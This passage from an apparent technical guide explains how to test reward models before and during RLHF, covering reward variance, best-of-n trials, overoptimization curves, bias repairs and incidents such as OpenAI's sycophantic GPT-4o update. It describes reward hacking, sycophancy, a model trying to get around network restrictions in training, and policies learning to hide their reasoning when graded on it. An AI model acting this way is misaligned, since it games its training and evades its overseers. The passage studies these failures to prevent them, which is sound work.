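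A policy learns by comparing its own answers. If a reward model gives 16 answers to a visa question scores between 2.00 and 2.01, it may rank them perfectly, but the policy gets almost no signal about which to prefer. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the policy's answers to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

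(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance of a reward model's scores is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer, however accurate the model is. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise the variance without improving anything, so reward models need a common scale before anyone compares them.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. The researchers made a sixth reward model, with perfect accuracy and little variance, by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of the six.

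A perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

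The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence against accuracy, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow. They also found that, with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether the change is an improvement. Some of the variance in the team's reward model comes from scoring confident visa answers higher, which would only make the policy learn the wrong thing faster.

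The experiment also supports testing a reward model on the policy's own answers. The reward model trained on none of those answers was 76% accurate on other models' answers but only 59% accurate on the policy's. The one trained entirely on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% accurate on the policy's. The first would score higher on a public benchmark, but reward models like it were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

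A reward model can also suit one policy and not another, because its scores may vary more across one policy's answers than across another's. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several starting policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* validates its benchmark by training policies from a single language model of half a billion parameters. This keeps differences between starting models out of the comparison, but the benchmark's ranking of reward models may not hold for a larger assistant.

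The team can measure reward variance with little compute by sampling 16 answers to each of a few hundred training prompts and scoring them. If answers to the same prompt about official procedures get nearly the same score, training will probably teach the assistant little about those procedures, however accurate the reward model is on them.

### Forecasting how behaviour will change

A team often wants to know something more specific than whether the policy will improve, such as whether it will write longer answers or drop its warnings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict this from the current policy's answers. When a team replaces one reward model with another, they expect a feature f to change in proportion to

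average over prompts of Cov( f, new score − old score )

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt. It is positive if answers with more of the feature gain more from the replacement.

For example, suppose the fictional team repairs its reward model and rescores four answers to one visa question. The two confident answers lose 0.6 and 0.4 points, and the two cautious ones gain 0.1 each. If the team marks confident answers 1 and cautious ones 0, the covariance between the mark and the change in score is −0.15, so training with the repaired model should make confident answers less common. A team with no earlier reward model can use the score instead of the change in score.

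Wang and colleagues tested the forecast by retraining copies of a reward model so that each rewarded certain features more or less than the original did. The features were headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. The researchers fixed their forecasts before starting 54 reinforcement learning runs from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where it agreed across the six versions. It also explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 training steps.

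A forecast based on matched pairs, which measured how far the score fell when a feature was deleted from an answer, explained only 50% of the change. Most of the gap between the two forecasts came from length, where matched pairs explained 7% of the change and the covariance explained 84%. Answers with many headings tend to be long, so rewarding headings makes the policy write longer answers even if length doesn't affect the score.

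The 0.8-point result in the team's matched-pair test shows that the reward model scores confident answers higher, but training will also change other traits that tend to accompany confidence in the assistant's answers. If confident answers are usually shorter, for example, the assistant may also become terse.

The method also worked when Wang and colleagues replaced the original reward model with three better ones, as a developer might. It correctly predicted the direction of all seven changes on which the forecasts agreed, and explained 66% of the change without any refitting. However, these results come from one small policy and one group of related reward models. Following a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers also excluded two of the eight altered reward models because the policy's answers kept growing until many hit the length limit, although a team would most want to foresee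 runs like these.

Quality was harder to predict than features. The researchers tried to predict the gap between the reward model's score and a gold reward taken from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the altered reward models closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the ranking had roughly reversed, though the three better reward models kept their order throughout. The choice of gold reward weakens this result because it came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, in which the automatic bias search had found a bias toward invented details.

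### Trial optimization

The most direct way to find out what optimization will do is to try some. In trial optimization, a team optimizes against the reward model on a small scale and checks the results with a more trusted measure. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method because it needs no training:

1. Draw 256 answers from the starting assistant to each of 200 prompts.
2. For n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, keep the answer that the reward model scores highest among the first n.
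3. Have people compare each selected answer with an ordinary one, without telling them which is which.
4. Plot the reward model's score and the share of comparisons that the selected answers win, both against n.

If the score keeps rising but the selected answers start to win less often, overoptimization has begun. With 200 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

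A team with an automatic gold reward can use its samples more efficiently. Suppose it draws N answers and sorts them from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i is the best of a random n of them with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each answer's gold reward by this probability gives the expected result for any n, with much less noise than picking one set of n at random. For n = 64 and N = 1,000, about 45 top answers carry 95% of the weight, so the other 955 hardly need a gold score.

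#### Frozen reward models in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration that such trials are needed, and the source of the frozen-reward experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced. In the paper's normal procedure, the reward model and the agent learned together. An annotator, usually a program with access to the game's score, compared clips of the agent's play lasting under two seconds and gave up to 6,800 labels during training. Whenever the agent changed its behaviour, the annotator gave new labels.

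Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model and stopped this feedback. Freezing the reward model didn't change how it scored a given clip, so an accuracy test on the old clips would have given the same result before and after. But the new agent found situations that those clips didn't cover. Having helped to train one good agent therefore doesn't show that a reward model is fit to train the next.

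#### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true quality closely enough to fit formulas to it. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled the preference pairs for proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward gained is

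R(d) = d(α − βd)

and the divergence is again ln n − (n − 1)/n. Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

If the fictional team fits this formula to its own trial and gets α = 1 and β = 0.3, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.67. That is a KL divergence of d² = 2.8 nats, or n of about 43.

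| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near the top. Best-of-16 sampling already gives 96% of the largest possible gain, so stopping early loses little.

Finding the peak from small trials is much less reliable. Dividing the formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so exact measurements at n = 4 and n = 16 would be enough to find both constants. But if each measured gain is off by 0.05, the estimated peak falls at n = 12 when the first is too high and the second too low, and above n = 100,000 when the errors go the other way. Rather than extrapolate, the team should therefore run the trial at least as far as it plans to optimize.

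Gao and colleagues think the downturn happens mostly because the optimized answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before the downturn. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size made little difference, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

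Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment this year with newer models. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly with

√(log M)

which fitted well even when a third of the labels were wrong. Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly more than going from 10,000 to 100,000 does. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. It doesn't say how large the budget should be to begin with, so a team still needs a trial to find out.

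The curves can also differ between subjects. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, reward models picked the best of up to 32 answers, and many overoptimized on programming problems. The fictional team should draw a separate curve for official procedures, because a gain on general knowledge could hide a loss there.

These studies mostly used a reward model as the gold reward, and reward models share mistakes. If the gold model also gives higher scores to confident visa answers, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to prefer the cautious ones. Gao and colleagues list these shared mistakes as one reason their results might not transfer. Another is the difference between what labellers mark as better and what people want.

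#### A trial that changed the policy

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's mistakes to decide when to trust it. The reward model scores computer-generated videos of what a robot arm would do, and the highest-scoring action can replace an existing training example. However, the model sometimes gives a high score to an action that would end in a collision or an unstable grasp. The researchers therefore carried out thousands of actions in simulation and trained a second model, the auditor, to recognize when the reward model had overestimated the result.

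Letting the auditor veto risky replacements, with the reward model unchanged, raised the trained policy's success rate by 1.47 percentage points, to 76.25%. The effect is small, but it is an average over three training runs with 2,000 test episodes each. The policy learned by imitation, which is a weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning.

### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

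If the team's trial peaks at 2.8 nats, it can't simply stop reinforcement learning at 2.8 nats, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and the gold reward followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak would be at 106 nats instead of 2.8. The constants have to be fitted separately for each method, so this isn't a forecast, but the comparison shows that a number of nats means little unless you know which method produced it.

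Best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results somewhat better when compared by the reward model's score than by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against that score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the score and gold reward, then reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n. A team testing a reward model could therefore note how far the score has risen when gold reward starts to fall in its best-of-n test, and start checking the policy closely well before training reaches that level.

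Even best-of-n sampling can fail to predict the trained policy, because it only chooses among answers that the starting assistant already writes. Reinforcement learning can gradually reach answers that no practical number of samples would contain. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but two of the three policies trained on them with reinforcement learning quickly deteriorated through reward hacking. A bad best-of-n result is still a good reason not to train on a reward model, but a good result is weaker evidence that training will go well.

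Training methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline in quality.

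A team that plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include a short RL run in the trial, with the same algorithm and KL penalty as the full run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the same is true of the team's setup, a trial with an unusually strong penalty would cover less of the curve.

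The length of the trial also matters. Wang and colleagues' altered reward models ranked differently at step 200 than at step 30, so a team that stopped after 30 steps would have chosen the wrong one. The policies that moved furthest from their starting point tended to end up with larger gaps between proxy and gold reward. Policies moved most when the reward model had been changed to reward headings less, which is the kind of change a team makes to fix a bias.

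Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence during training and recomputing the covariance from a saved copy of the policy. In one of their runs, the reward model's incentive for formatting doubled by step 400, and in another it changed sign. The fictional team can save a copy of the assistant every 50 steps, have people compare its visa answers with the original assistant's, and repeat the covariance calculation on the new answers. If the trial stops at 20 nats, the comparisons give no direct evidence of what the assistant will write at 40 nats.

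## Deciding, repairing and rechecking

The fictional team's reward model ranks 85% of typical pairs correctly, but only 47% of pairs about visas and other official procedures. The team can use the reward model as it is, use it with a limit on optimization, repair it, or reject it and look for another source of reward. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a policy can exploit one serious fault even if the reward model does well elsewhere.

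### Setting thresholds before testing

The team should write down which results would lead to which action before it runs any tests. People who have spent months on a reward model can usually find reasons to excuse a bad score. If the model scores badly on official procedures, for example, they can point out that sixty pairs is a small sample, that the category makes up only 12% of the test, and that 85% overall is respectable. All of these points are true, but nobody would have proposed them in advance as reasons to ignore the category.

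The team might adopt these rules:

- In every category that makes up at least 10% of the training prompts, the whole 95% confidence interval for accuracy must lie above 70%.
- For any feature that the trusted judge dislikes, the whole interval for the reward model's preference must lie below 0.3 points.
- At the planned level of optimization, people must still prefer the selected answers to ordinary ones in every category.

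Applying the first two rules to the interval instead of the estimate makes it harder for a reward model to pass a small test by luck. With 60 pairs, the reward model would have to get 49 right (82%) to pass the first rule. With 380 pairs, about 75% would be enough.

These cut-offs are the team's judgement, because the experiments that compare reward models with the policies they train include too few reward models to establish a pass mark. A 70% cut-off would be harsh if even a perfect model of majority opinion matched only 75% of the labels, so the team should measure how often its labellers agree before settling on it.

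The rules need to cover false alarms too. If the team tests 20 harmless features and each has a 5% chance of looking like a bias, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team can retest an apparent bias on new pairs, as long as it agrees beforehand to accept the second result.

### Combining the results

The table lists the team's results, including those of a search and a trial that it has since completed.

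| Test | Result | Action it supports | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 typical pairs | 85% (82–88%) | Use | Weak categories and rare faults |
| Accuracy on 60 pairs about official procedures | 47% (34–59%) | Repair | That the model favours worse answers instead of guessing |
| Matched pairs, confident against cautious | +0.8 points (0.52–1.08); judge prefers confident 30% of the time | Repair | Biases that nobody has named |
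| Reading 500 general-knowledge answers | None both bad and highly scored | Use with a limit | A failure rate of up to 0.6% |
| Search for failures on visa prompts | People confirm 80 of 100 reported failures | Repair | Failures that the search's judge misses |
| Spread of scores over 16 answers per prompt | Similar in every category | Use | That the scores differ for the wrong reasons |
| Best-of-n trial | True quality peaks near n = 43 | Use with a limit | A loss on one subject, or faults that only reinforcement learning reaches |

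Three of the results support a repair, and all three concern official procedures. Limiting optimization wouldn't solve the problem. Limits help against rare answers, because the policy has to move a long way to reach them, but confident answers about visas are already common. If half of the assistant's visa answers are confident, the policy has to move only 0.7 nats to make all of them confident, and the trial didn't peak until 2.8 nats.

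If the peak in the trial had been the only problem, the team could have gone ahead with a limit, using the rise in the reward model's score at the peak to decide when to pause for human checks.

The team could also leave visa prompts out of the training run. This avoids directly rewarding confident visa answers, but the assistant may still learn a confident tone from other prompts and use it for visa questions.

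Rejecting the reward model makes sense if repaired versions keep failing new tests, or if labellers can't judge the answers. For example, if labellers can't tell a real visa fee from an invented one, more of their labels won't help. The team would do better to use a programmatic verifier that checks fees against the official lists.

### Four kinds of repair

#### New preference data

New labels are the most direct repair when the old labels caused the fault. The team could give labellers the official fee lists and ask them to compare 3,000 new pairs of visa answers. At three labels per pair and two minutes per label, that is 300 hours of work. The team would then refit the reward model on the old and new pairs together, and could add bad answers found in its search, as in adversarial training.

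The new pairs can introduce another fault. Cautious answers tend to be longer, so if they win every time, the reward model may learn to reward longer answers. It may also learn to reward warnings about nationality when the fee is the same for everyone. The team should include pairs in which the confident answer is better. Small imbalances matter, since about 100 pairs were enough to create a preference for lists in the formatting experiments.

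For comparison with their own method in *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried a related repair, fine-tuning five reward models on a mixture of matched pairs and ordinary preference pairs. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 points on three bias benchmarks, but one model, InternLM2-7B, got worse on two of them.

#### Editing the scoring layer

BiasReducer changes only w, the weights a scalar reward model uses to turn a list of numbers, h, into a score. The researchers first train a type of sparse autoencoder on the differences in h between chosen and rejected answers. They reserve one feature for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The autoencoder learns these features from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that add or remove an attribute.

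The method then finds the direction C in which h tends to change along with an attribute, and removes some or all of that direction from the weights:

w_new = w − λ · [ (w · C) / (C · C) ] · C

Each attribute has its own strength, λ, set to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. The method is algebraically the same as Fein and colleagues' subtraction from h, so the two differ only in how the direction and strength are chosen.

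Suppose this direction accounts for the whole 0.8 points by which the team's reward model favours confident visa answers. An edit with λ = 1 removes all 0.8 points, and one with λ = 0.5 leaves 0.4. The edit also removes anything else along the direction, which might include a legitimate preference for answers that state the fee at all.

For each new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This doesn't require information about which answers are better. A sample of 200 examples led to the same choice of attributes as the full dataset 97% of the time.

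Combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human preferences chosen because style conflicts with them. These gains are large for a change to one layer, but 50.8% is about what guessing would give, and three of the five reward models remained below 50% on that set.

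Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with the original version of one reward model and, separately, with the edited version. Training with the original increased the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited version increased it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, rated both policies less sycophantic when they were trained with the edited version. It rated the quality of Qwen's answers slightly higher and Llama's about the same. This reward model had gained more from the edits than the other four on two of the three benchmarks, so the result may overstate how well the method works.

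The fictional team could use BiasReducer to reduce the reward model's preference for confidence. The team would still need another way to deal with invented fees, because BiasReducer corrects only the attributes on its list.

#### Correction at scoring time

A developer can adjust the reward model's scores without changing the model. One common length penalty subtracts 0.001 points for every character in an answer. It takes almost no work to apply, but it would make the team's problem worse, because a 150-character warning about nationality would lower a cautious answer's score by another 0.15 points.

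Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, make the correction inside the network instead. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. Each time the reward model scores an answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity over a set of examples. They do this to compare two answers as if they had the same amount of each feature.

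The gains were small and mixed. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers also used the corrected reward models to label training data for DPO. In comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, three of the four resulting policies won more often than their counterparts trained with uncorrected reward models, and one won slightly less often.

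An older method, tested for comparison, estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard comparisons from 49.8% to 80.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, and a team that looked only at the hard comparisons would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

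Shinoda and colleagues chose how many neurons to alter by trying 100 of 16,807 possible combinations on 500 examples, and acknowledge that this could lead to overfitting. A team that copies the method would have to repeat the search for its own reward model.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. With three models, training and scoring take about three times the compute.

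Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. If three models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the errors in their average have a standard deviation of 0.58 points. But if all three overrate confident answers by 0.8 points, so does their average. If the lowest score is used instead, an answer is overrated only when every model overrates it, but a single model that underrates a good answer is enough to make its score too low.

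A 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Shinoda and colleagues cite, says in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble is probably worth the extra compute for failures specific to one reward model, since attacks on one model mostly failed on others. It is a poor repair for faults in the labels used to train all its members.

#### Retesting the repaired model

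The fictional team chooses new preference data because the fault seems to come from its existing labels. It can't use the old visa pairs to check the repair, since it studied them when deciding what to change, so it needs new prompts and new labels for the check.

The repaired reward model correctly ranks 304 of 380 new pairs about official procedures, or 80%, with an interval of 76% to 84%, so it passes the first rule. On 200 new matched pairs, it scores the confident version an average of 0.12 points higher, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.40. It fails the second rule because the true average difference could be above 0.3.

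About 700 matched pairs would narrow the margin to 0.15 points. The team should commit to that number before collecting more pairs, and test the rule only once, when it has them all. Checking after every 50 pairs and stopping at the first pass would again make a lucky pass more likely.

It should also repeat the tests that the old reward model passed, since correcting one bias can strengthen another, as it did in OffsetBias.

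### Rechecking during training

A repaired reward model that passes every test may still misjudge answers later in training, because the tests used answers from the starting assistant and training will change how the assistant answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization as a result of this shift. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well but be far off elsewhere. Similarly, a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly may fit them well on the starting policy's answers and badly on answers from later in training. More labels on the old answers would only improve the fit where it is already good. The paper argues that even with unlimited data of that kind, training may not find the best policy.

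Every 50 training steps, the fictional team can run this check:

1. Draw 16 answers to each of 100 prompts from the latest copy of the assistant.
2. Have people read the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and look for serious faults.
3. Have people compare that answer with another of the 16, chosen at random, and record how often they agree with the reward model.
4. List the words and phrases that have become much more common since training began, and test whether the reward model favours them.

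If 5% of the highest-scoring answers have a serious fault, reading 100 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. The agreement rate is less precise. If it was measured on 100 pairs at the start and 100 now, a fall from 85% to 75% is within the 11-point margin of error, so the team should look for a decline over several checks.

The reward model's agreement with people can fall because the model is failing or because the latest answers are closer in quality and so harder to rank. The number of serious faults is easier to interpret, and the team can set a rule for it in advance, such as pausing the run if 3 of the 100 answers invent a fee.

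#### Online relabelling

The labels from these checks can also go into the reward model's training data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which each round begins with two answers from the current policy and a judgement of which is better. The developer adds this pair to all the earlier ones, refits the reward model, trains the policy against it, and starts again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites work on Claude and Llama models as evidence that the approach works in real systems, but that work dates from 2022 to 2024 and may not describe current practice.

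When two models are trained together, the order of their updates can matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a generative judge and a second model, the scorer, that scores the judge's written critiques. Each training iteration updates the scorer on the judge's latest critiques before using the scorer's output, because a scorer trained only on early critiques may be poorly calibrated for later ones.

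Relabelling doesn't guarantee stable training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that the performance of earlier online RLHF methods collapsed after some number of batches. The paper's own method, which alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, avoided the collapse and did better than versions without a reward model. A simulator made the preference choices, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with tired or inconsistent people.

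The team can prepare a fixed set of tests that runs automatically after each refit of the reward model. The set can include the typical pairs, the matched pairs for confidence and some of the failures the team found in its search. The team should also keep some of the new labels out of training, because the fixed tests can't measure accuracy on the latest answers.

### The creature words

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar in conversation, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and use of "goblin" by far more. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language.

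This reward tended to favour the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, but that percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. If it means 16 datasets out of 21, for example, a word that had no effect on the reward would have about a 1.3% chance of such a lopsided result. That is good evidence about two words that people already suspected. But if a team screened 10,000 words that had no effect on the reward, about 130 would look just as suspicious, so the team would need to retest any suspicious words on new outputs.

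The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy style, perhaps partly because the model was later fine-tuned on its own outputs. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

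An accuracy test would almost certainly have missed this fault, because creature words were rare and did little harm to any single answer. Testing with matched pairs would have confirmed it quickly, but only after someone had thought to test for mentions of goblins. An automatic bias search might have flagged creature metaphors if enough of the sampled answers contained them.

The fourth step of the team's recheck, listing words that are becoming more common, would have had the best chance of catching the habit because it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular word first. If OpenAI had made such lists during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt, it could also have seen the habit spread. OpenAI did track mention rates this way, but only after it began investigating.

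### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together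 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the user-feedback signal adds 1 point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by

0.8 · (−0.5) + 0.2 · 1 = −0.2

and training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is

0.6 · (−0.5) + 0.4 · 1 = +0.1

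and training encourages it, although neither signal has changed. Testing each signal separately would give the same results in both cases.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

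Scoring matched pairs with the combined reward would probably have caught the sycophancy problem before training. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so testers could have checked for it directly by writing a flattering and a frank version of each answer and scoring both under the old and new weights. The post-mortem describes training separate adjustments into one updated model and evaluating that model, but it doesn't mention testing the combined reward this way.

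Trial optimization could easily have missed the problem. If OpenAI had used quick user votes as the gold reward, those votes would have had the same fault as the thumbs-up signal. So would a test of how accurately the reward model predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial needed judges who applied the Model Spec, or a measure of how users felt about the advice weeks later.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, went further. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him calling it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all, because he thought nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. That seems too strict as a general rule. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, and a team can give the signal a small weight alongside other signals and test the combination.

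After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems with personality, reliability and deception block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This threshold is like the fictional team's, but it applies to the finished model.

### What laboratories say about checking graders

Laboratories often use "grader" to mean a model or program that scores a policy's work during training. In their public statements this year, OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail about monitoring and containing the policy than about testing graders before a run.

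OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 for safer reinforcement learning come closest. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend reviewing training datasets manually and with AI agents, and tuning graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. They also call for blocking thresholds, but these concern models that recognize when someone is testing them. The article mentions no minimum accuracy for a grader and no test for its biases.

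Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations". This resembles trial optimization, though the stated purpose was to assess the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says models and safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

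Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks this summer. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some will stay paused until people have reviewed them. An environment includes the tasks, the tools and usually the reward rules, so such a review could cover graders.

Anthropic has also looked for reward hacking in its policies' behavior. It says the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's evaluations, includes such investigations. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that model's system card. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Reviews like this can find faults that no one predicted, but only after the policy has been rewarded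 for exploiting them.

Even an accurate, unbiased grader needs a basic check of what input it receives, as a failure this year showed. In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders received the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to avoid this because a policy rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models.

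The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes a guess that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It also discusses auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward model. If 3% of inputs contain text that the grader shouldn't see, 100 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one such input. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%, so a developer with many environments should sample each one separately. The fictional team has only one environment and could read 100 inputs in an afternoon.

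Outside assessors may provide more information. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to training data and source code where an assessment needs it. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to its announcement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That question is narrower than whether the graders reward good answers.

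## What a good reward model does not show about the policy

Suppose the fictional team's repaired reward model passed every test and scored every visa answer correctly. The team would then know that training rewarded good answers. It still wouldn't know why the trained assistant gives them, and the reason matters when users ask questions that training did not cover.

Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap. It is the difference between the reward that training supplied and the reward that the trained policy seems to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the reward that would explain observed behaviour, so a perfect one would recover the reward that the policy seems to pursue.

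A policy can turn out badly even when its reward model is good, and some causes of this are easy to notice. If rewards are too rare, or if the policy never tries the better behaviour, the policy will score poorly during training. The problem is much harder to notice when a policy earns high reward throughout training and departs from the intended goal only on new inputs. Testing the reward model on its own can't reveal this, because the fault is in the policy.

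### A correct reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

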